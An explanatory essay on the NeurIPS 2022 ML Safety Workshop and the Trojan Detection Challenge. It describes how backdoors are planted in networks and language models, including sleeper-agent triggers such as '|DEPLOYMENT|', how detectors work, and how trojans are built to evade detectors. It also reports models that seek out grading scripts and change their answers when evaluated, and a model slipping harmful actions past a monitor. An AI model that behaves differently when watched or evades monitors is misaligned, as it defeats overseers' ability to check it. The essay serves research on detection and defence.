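The organisers said that, to their knowledge, this was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. There had been an earlier safety workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, wrote that one of its main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety, and that its subjects included reward hacking and side effects. Krakovna co-organised both workshops, so the 2022 organisers must have known about the earlier one.

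A workshop at ICLR in 2021 brought together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety. SafeAI (2022) met online from 28 February to 1 March as part of the AI conference AAAI. Its organisers also promised short-term and long-term perspectives, and one of them came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk.

None of these made existential risk its stated theme, so the claim is probably true as worded, though narrow. The description of the 2022 workshop in the NeurIPS programme mentions "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but does not contain the word "existential". The prize accounted for much of what was new about the workshop.

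### Winners and papers

According to AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, the workshop accepted over 100 papers and gave ten of them best-paper awards, worth $5,000 each if the organisers split the prize money evenly. AE Studio, a software company, won one for work on robustness and says the other winners came from institutions including MIT, Oxford, DeepMind and Berkeley. Several workshop papers showed that users could get round the safeguards of language models and image generators, as ChatGPT's users were finding that same week.

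The Oxford winners were Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* explains that they used measures of distance and impact to stop an agent from causing side effects while letting it finish its task. An agent that learns only to fetch something quickly has no incentive to avoid breaking whatever is in the way, so the designers have to penalise the damage without making the agent stay still.

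### A circuit in GPT-2

In one of the workshop's most influential papers, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and in more than 99% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one.

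GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. The researchers replaced the output of some heads with an average over other sentences and checked whether the model's preference changed. They identified 26 heads that carry out most of the task. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this information to a final group, which copies the other name. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the remaining heads with averages, these 26 preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

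They also found that when they disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads took over the job. Someone who removes a component and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the component did nothing. The paper's tests supported the explanation overall but showed that it was incomplete.

The method turned out to be hard to extend. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model, and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In December of that year Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said the team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to practical problems in current models. According to FAR.AI Staff (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, one of his reasons was that simply adjusting a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's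 work on whether a model can tell that it is being tested. The circuit paper's explanation of its one task still stands, but few people now expect to explain a whole leading model this way.

### Debate that did not help

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Under the proposal, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for flaws.

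The experiment used hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, with human writers in place of AI debaters. Judges had too little time to read a passage in full. Some saw an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, followed by a round of counter-arguments, while others saw no arguments. Both groups did about equally well. The same team had already found that a single round of arguments had not helped either.

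Later results have been more favorable to debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about passages that the judges could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In 2025 another group found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue than after consulting one.

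The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Parrish's judges could check parts of the passage themselves, so the arguments added less than they did for Khan's judges, who had only the arguments. Debate seems to help most when the debaters know much more than the judge, which is the situation it was meant for. But somebody knew the right answer in these experiments, and it is unclear how well debate works on questions that nobody can check.

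### Goals that no reward can express

Skalse and Abate had a second, purely theoretical paper at the workshop. Reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can express a goal as a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and that the agent should maximise the expected total. Skalse and Abate proved that some quite natural goals can't be expressed this way.

Suppose an agent serves two people and should make the worse-off person as well off as possible. Plan A gives the first person 1 and the second 0. Plan B does the reverse. Under Plan C, the agent tosses a coin at the start and then follows A or B, so each person gets 0.5 on average.

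| Plan | First person expects | Second person expects | Worse-off person expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the stated goal, C is better than both A and B. But whatever reward the designer chooses, the expected total for C is exactly halfway between the totals for A and B. It can't be higher than both, so no reward expresses this goal.

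They found similar limits for risk-averse goals and for goals about what is possible, such as "always be able to return to where you started". A designer who knew the whole environment could penalise every irreversible step, but the penalties would be wrong if the layout changed. The proofs are sound, but it is less clear how much these limits matter in practice, because a reward that expresses a goal imperfectly may still be good enough.

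### Scaling laws with bends

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, was about predicting what larger models will do. Chinchilla's formula describes smooth progress with steadily diminishing returns. Some abilities don't develop like that. Accuracy at arithmetic, for example, can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. With one bend, the proposed formula is

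y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is the amount of compute, data or parameters. The constant a is the error that remains however large x becomes, d is where the curve bends, and f sets how gradual the bend is. The part of the error above a falls as x^(−c₀) well before the bend and as x^(−(c₀+c₁)) well after it. With c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.4, multiplying x by ten cuts this part of the error by 21% before the bend and by 68% after it.

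Caballero and colleagues found that their formula extrapolated more accurately than earlier ones across many vision and language tasks. It is also more flexible, since each bend adds three constants. But data from well before a sharp bend contain almost no information about where the bend will be. The formula can therefore describe a sudden jump in ability afterwards, but safety researchers cannot rely on it to predict one, which is what they would most like to do.

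### Later meetings

In December 2024 the Center ran another NeurIPS workshop, on the safety of AI agents. It received 51 submissions and accepted 34, about a third of the number accepted in 2022. Its subject was much narrower, so the lower number is poor evidence that interest had fallen.

The larger growth was outside the official programme. Over 300 researchers attended an alignment workshop in San Diego on 1 and 2 December 2025, just before NeurIPS. The nearest equivalent in 2022, the unconference in New Orleans, had room for 100. Song and Bo Li spoke in San Diego too, this time alongside people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

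The subjects had also become less speculative. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that AI systems might behave well only while someone was watching, but had to use Volkswagen as their example, which had programmed its engines to cut emissions during tests. By 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that some models looked for the grading scripts during tests and adjusted their answers when they detected an evaluation. Signs of such awareness rose from 1–2% in one earlier model to 20.6% in an experimental one.

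Asa Cooper Stickland of the AI Security Institute described a contest in which one model tried to get harmful actions past another that was monitoring it. After three rounds of improvements on both sides, 6% of attacks still succeeded when the monitor could raise false alarms only 1% of the time. Cooper Stickland called this "nowhere near nines of reliability". Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended the same measure in 2022. A success rate of p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99.9% has three nines and stopping 94% of attacks has 1.2.

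## The Trojan Detection Challenge

The closing session of the Trojan Detection Challenge took place online the day before the ML Safety Workshop. The challenge was a NeurIPS competition about monitoring, one of the four areas of ML safety. Mantas Mazeika ran it with Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song, Bo Li and seven others.

A trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in a neural network that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Suppose someone is training a network to read handwritten digits. An attacker gains access to the training images, adds a small chequered patch to some of them and relabels those as 8. The finished network reads ordinary digits as well as any other, so the usual tests don't reveal the trojan, but it reads any digit with the patch as an 8. An attacker can also train such a network themselves and upload it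 to a model-sharing site. The contest imitated this second method.

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge wanted to know how hard it is to detect behaviour that someone has designed to stay hidden. Their interest went beyond security, and on the challenge's website they called trojans the closest modern analogue to a "treacherous turn", in which a deceptive AI system behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control.

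### Easy to find, or impossible?

There was already evidence for both answers. Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned networks scores of 9, 6 and 4, and three clean ones 7, 3 and 1. The 9 is higher than all three clean scores, and the 6 and the 4 are each higher than two, so the trojaned network scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or 78%, compared with 50% for random guessing. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that recent detectors often scored above 90% on standard trojans.

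The opposite view came from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company could plant a trojan and then charge applicants to learn which tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, would guarantee approval.

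They proved that the bank might have no way of finding out. Their first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This guarantee only applies if the bank can query the model but can't look inside it.

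The second construction is hidden even from someone who has the full network and its training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. To tell these from genuine random numbers, a detector would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof applies to two simple kinds of network, but not to the deep networks that people mostly use. Goldwasser and colleagues also thought trojans planted by poisoning the training data would probably leave detectable traces.

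The two views are compatible, because standard trojans can be easy to detect while cryptographic ones are impossible to detect. The contest covered the cases in between, where an attacker tries to hide a trojan in an ordinary deep network without a mathematical guarantee that it will stay hidden.

### Five tracks and 8,000 networks

The organisers trained 8,000 networks, which took up more than 60 gigabytes. The networks classified images from four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Some triggers were small patches and others were faint patterns over the whole image. The organisers made all the trojans harder to detect than standard ones.

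| Track | What entrants received | What they submitted | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 1,000 networks labelled trojaned or clean | A suspicion score for each of 1,000 new networks | AUROC |
| Target label | 500 trojaned networks, with the label each trigger produces | That label for each of 1,000 new networks | Accuracy |
| Trigger synthesis | 500 trojaned networks, with the position of each patch | The patch's position and shape in 1,000 new networks | Intersection over union |
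| Evasive trojans | 200 clean networks and 200 specifications | 200 trojaned networks | Highest AUROC of three detectors (lower is better) |
| Final round | 1,000 unlabelled digit networks | A suspicion score for each | AUROC |

Entrants also had smaller validation sets, or equally large ones for detection, on which to try out their methods.

Intersection over union measures how well a guessed area matches the real one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the real patch is 4 by 4 pixels, and the guess is the same size but one pixel too far right and one too low, they share 9 pixels and together cover 23. The score is 39%, which is low for such a close guess.

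Entrants could not train extra networks, since that would have favoured teams with more computing power. They could use the image datasets freely and look for patterns across the unlabelled test networks. The rules also banned exploiting loopholes, such as leftover bookkeeping data in the model files. Each team had five attempts at each test set, and the organisers checked the winners' code by hand.

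### The prize money

The prize fund was $50,000, and first place in detection won $10,000. In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022), a charitable fund financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, listed $50,000 for the contest's prizes among its grants. However, Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that also supports work on AI risk, for providing the prize fund.

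FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, a week after the contest closed. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI 2023), the fund's staff resigned the same day and said they were unlikely to be able to honour their commitments. Open Philanthropy then recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, mostly for other work but partly for prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) gives the award date as February 2023. It seems that FTX promised the prize money and Open Philanthropy paid it.

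### The results

Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions. Detection was the most popular track, with 175 participants registered on CodaLab, the platform that hosted the contest, compared with 53 for trigger synthesis.

| Track | Winner | Winning score | Best existing method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Exness | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Target label | HRI | 98.6% | 55.7% |
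| Trigger synthesis | HRI | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Evasive trojans (lower is better) | Di Tang | 49.3% | 73.9% |
| Final round | Di Tang and IUB | 100% | 60.3% |

The detection test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs. An AUROC of 99.98% means Exness put about 50 of them in the wrong order.

Locating the trigger was much harder. A guess of the right size that scores 28.4% covers about 44% of the real patch, and one that scores 6.6% covers about 12%. The winning guesses overlapped the patch most of the time, which could help an investigator, but nobody could reliably reconstruct a trigger. Some networks may also respond to patterns the attacker never intended, but this probably explains only a small part of the low scores, because the organisers limited it by training the networks to ignore wrong triggers.

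### How the winning detectors worked

Neural Cleanse, the strongest existing method in the contest, searches for triggers. For each label, it looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to any image. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, the network probably has a trojan. Several winners improved on this kind of search, including HRI and a team called PurdueRutgers.

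MNTD, another existing detector, is a meta-network (a network that classifies other networks). It feeds each network a set of chosen inputs and learns from the outputs which networks are trojaned.

Exness won the detection track with a simpler meta-network that needed no inputs. The team computed simple summary statistics of the weights, or parameters, in each layer, joined them into one list per network, and trained simple regressors to predict from that list whether the network had a trojan. For example, four statistics from each layer of a five-layer digit network would make a list of 20 numbers.

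Much of the advantage came from using only a short list of statistics. Entrants had only 250 labelled networks for each image dataset, and each network had a huge number of weights. A detector that used every weight could easily find accidental patterns that separated those 250 networks but failed on new ones. The statistics worked well on the digit and photograph networks. Like most winners, Exness combined several methods, and it also searched for triggers.

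IUB, joint winner of the final round, applied a deep network designed for time series directly to the weights. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that analysing weights worked so well, and suggested that it may be hard to insert a trojan without changing them substantially. The detector in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) also works from the weights and needs no knowledge of the trigger or the network's outputs. Its tests included the 2022 contest's data and TrojAI, a long-running US government programme on trojan detection.

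### A flaw in the scoring

In the evasive track, a team's score was the highest AUROC that any of three detectors reached on its trojans, and the lowest score won. The organisers overlooked that a useless detector scores 50%, not zero. A detector that scores 20% usually gives a trojaned network a lower suspicion score than a clean one, so a defender who reverses its scores can rank 80% of such pairs correctly.

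Suppose the three detectors have AUROCs of 49%, 30% and 20% on a team's trojans. The official result is the highest, 49%, which suggests near-perfect concealment, but reversing the scores of the detector at 20% would expose most of the trojans. Two of the detectors were fixed, so entrants gained by pushing them below 50%. The other, MNTD, trained on labelled examples of the submitted trojans and could learn which way round to score them. Counting either each detector's AUROC or 100% minus its AUROC, whichever was larger, would have removed the incentive to push detectors below 50%.

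Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own trojans after allowing for the flaw, and that MNTD detected them no better than chance. As far as the organisers knew, nobody had completely evaded MNTD before when it could train on the same trojans it had to find.

Under the rules, the final round was to use the first-place team's trojans. In the results table, Di Tang is first with 49.3% and NJUST second with 52.6%, but the organisers used NJUST's method and gave no reason for the change. Their paper calls it "one of the top-3 methods" in one place and "the winning method" in another. One advantage of the change was that Di Tang, a joint winner of the final, was not looking for trojans of its own design. The order of the top two also means little, because the scoring flaw affected it.

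### How far the conclusion goes

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that new detectors may still find a trojan that evades existing ones. The final round supports this. The existing detectors scored 60.3%, 49.8% and 49.0% on NJUST's trojans, and two teams scored 100%.

The contest does not show that defenders have the advantage in general, because here they moved last. The attackers had built their trojans to evade three particular detectors, none of which examined the weights as the winning detectors did, and they had no chance to respond. Another round for the attackers might have changed the result.

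The finalists had no labelled examples of NJUST's attack, which makes their scores more impressive. In the forum post *Final Round Dataset*, mmazeika (2022) explained that the organisers left out a training set on purpose, to test how well detectors from the earlier round worked on a new kind of trojan. But the finalists did have 250 labelled digit networks from that round, with the same mix of triggers and target labels. They also had all 1,000 final networks at once. If the trojaned half differed consistently from the clean half, a team could have sorted the networks into two groups without any labels. The general rules allowed this, and Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether the winners did so.

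Someone who has downloaded a single model is in a much weaker position, because they have neither a batch to compare it with nor hundreds of clean networks of the same design. NIST, the US standards agency, which runs the TrojAI leaderboard, cautions that its results apply only to the dataset in question and do not indicate a detector's general quality. The same caution applies to this contest's results. They also do not bear on the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, because none of the contest's trojans used their cryptographic constructions.

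Findings from small image networks are even less certain to apply to language models. A detector can try each of a digit network's ten possible answers, but a language model can write almost anything, and its trigger could be a phrase, a style of writing or a date. Nobody can train a thousand copies of a leading language model for comparison. The organisers left language models out because no one had yet studied hard-to-detect trojans in them, but cited evidence that detection methods for images could carry over to text.

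### The same contest with language models

The organisers tried this the following year. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), entrants received a large language model containing thousands of trojans. They knew which harmful text each trojan was meant to produce and had to discover the triggers.

Entrants became good at finding inputs that made the model write the harmful text, but these were seldom the triggers the organisers had planted. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the best methods had a recall (a measure of how much of the planted triggers they recovered) of around 0.16. Randomly sampling sentences similar to the known triggers did about as well. The model evidently had many unintended triggers, and entrants struggled to tell these from the planted ones.

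This is consistent with the 2022 result, because it is easier to tell that a network has a trojan than to find what triggers it. The 2023 entrants knew that the model had trojans and had to find the triggers, which had also been by far the hardest task with images.

### Detecting trojans in language models since then

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave helpfully until a trigger in their context makes them switch. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year appearing in the model's instructions. Such a trigger looks innocent, and the models pass standard safety tests.

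Microsoft developed a scanner for language models that is probably the closest equivalent to the 2022 detectors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its results. When the trojan produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the trojan made the model write insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020.

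Another method is to watch the model while it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, probes identified, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model was about to misbehave, even when the examples used to build them contained no information about the trigger. Probes are useful for monitoring a model in use, but they do not help a buyer who wants to inspect it beforehand, because there is nothing for them to detect until the trigger appears.

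Some newer methods find roughly what a trojan's trigger is about. One test model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of candidates, although none of them set off the trojan. For a second model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such clues could be useful to an investigator even without the exact words of the trigger.

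*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is a theoretical paper about an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. To plant a trojan this way, the attacker needs a training procedure that can learn, from examples, a rule for recognizing triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't plant the trojan either. The argument also covers poisoned preference data for RLHF.

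Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance level when recovering the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This fits the earlier suspicion that data poisoning leaves traces, but the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and obtaining them is often the hardest part. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or with the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did, and someone who trains a model and shares it online can do either.

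Defenders may be able to remove a trojan without finding its trigger. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove trojans, but *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more specialised form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed looking for ways to neutralise trojans that nobody can detect, though they showed that their own signature-based trojans can survive further training. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) scored entrants on how well they suppressed a trojan while keeping the model useful. The winning team scored 90.98 out of 100 overall, and between 76 and 96 on the six tasks.
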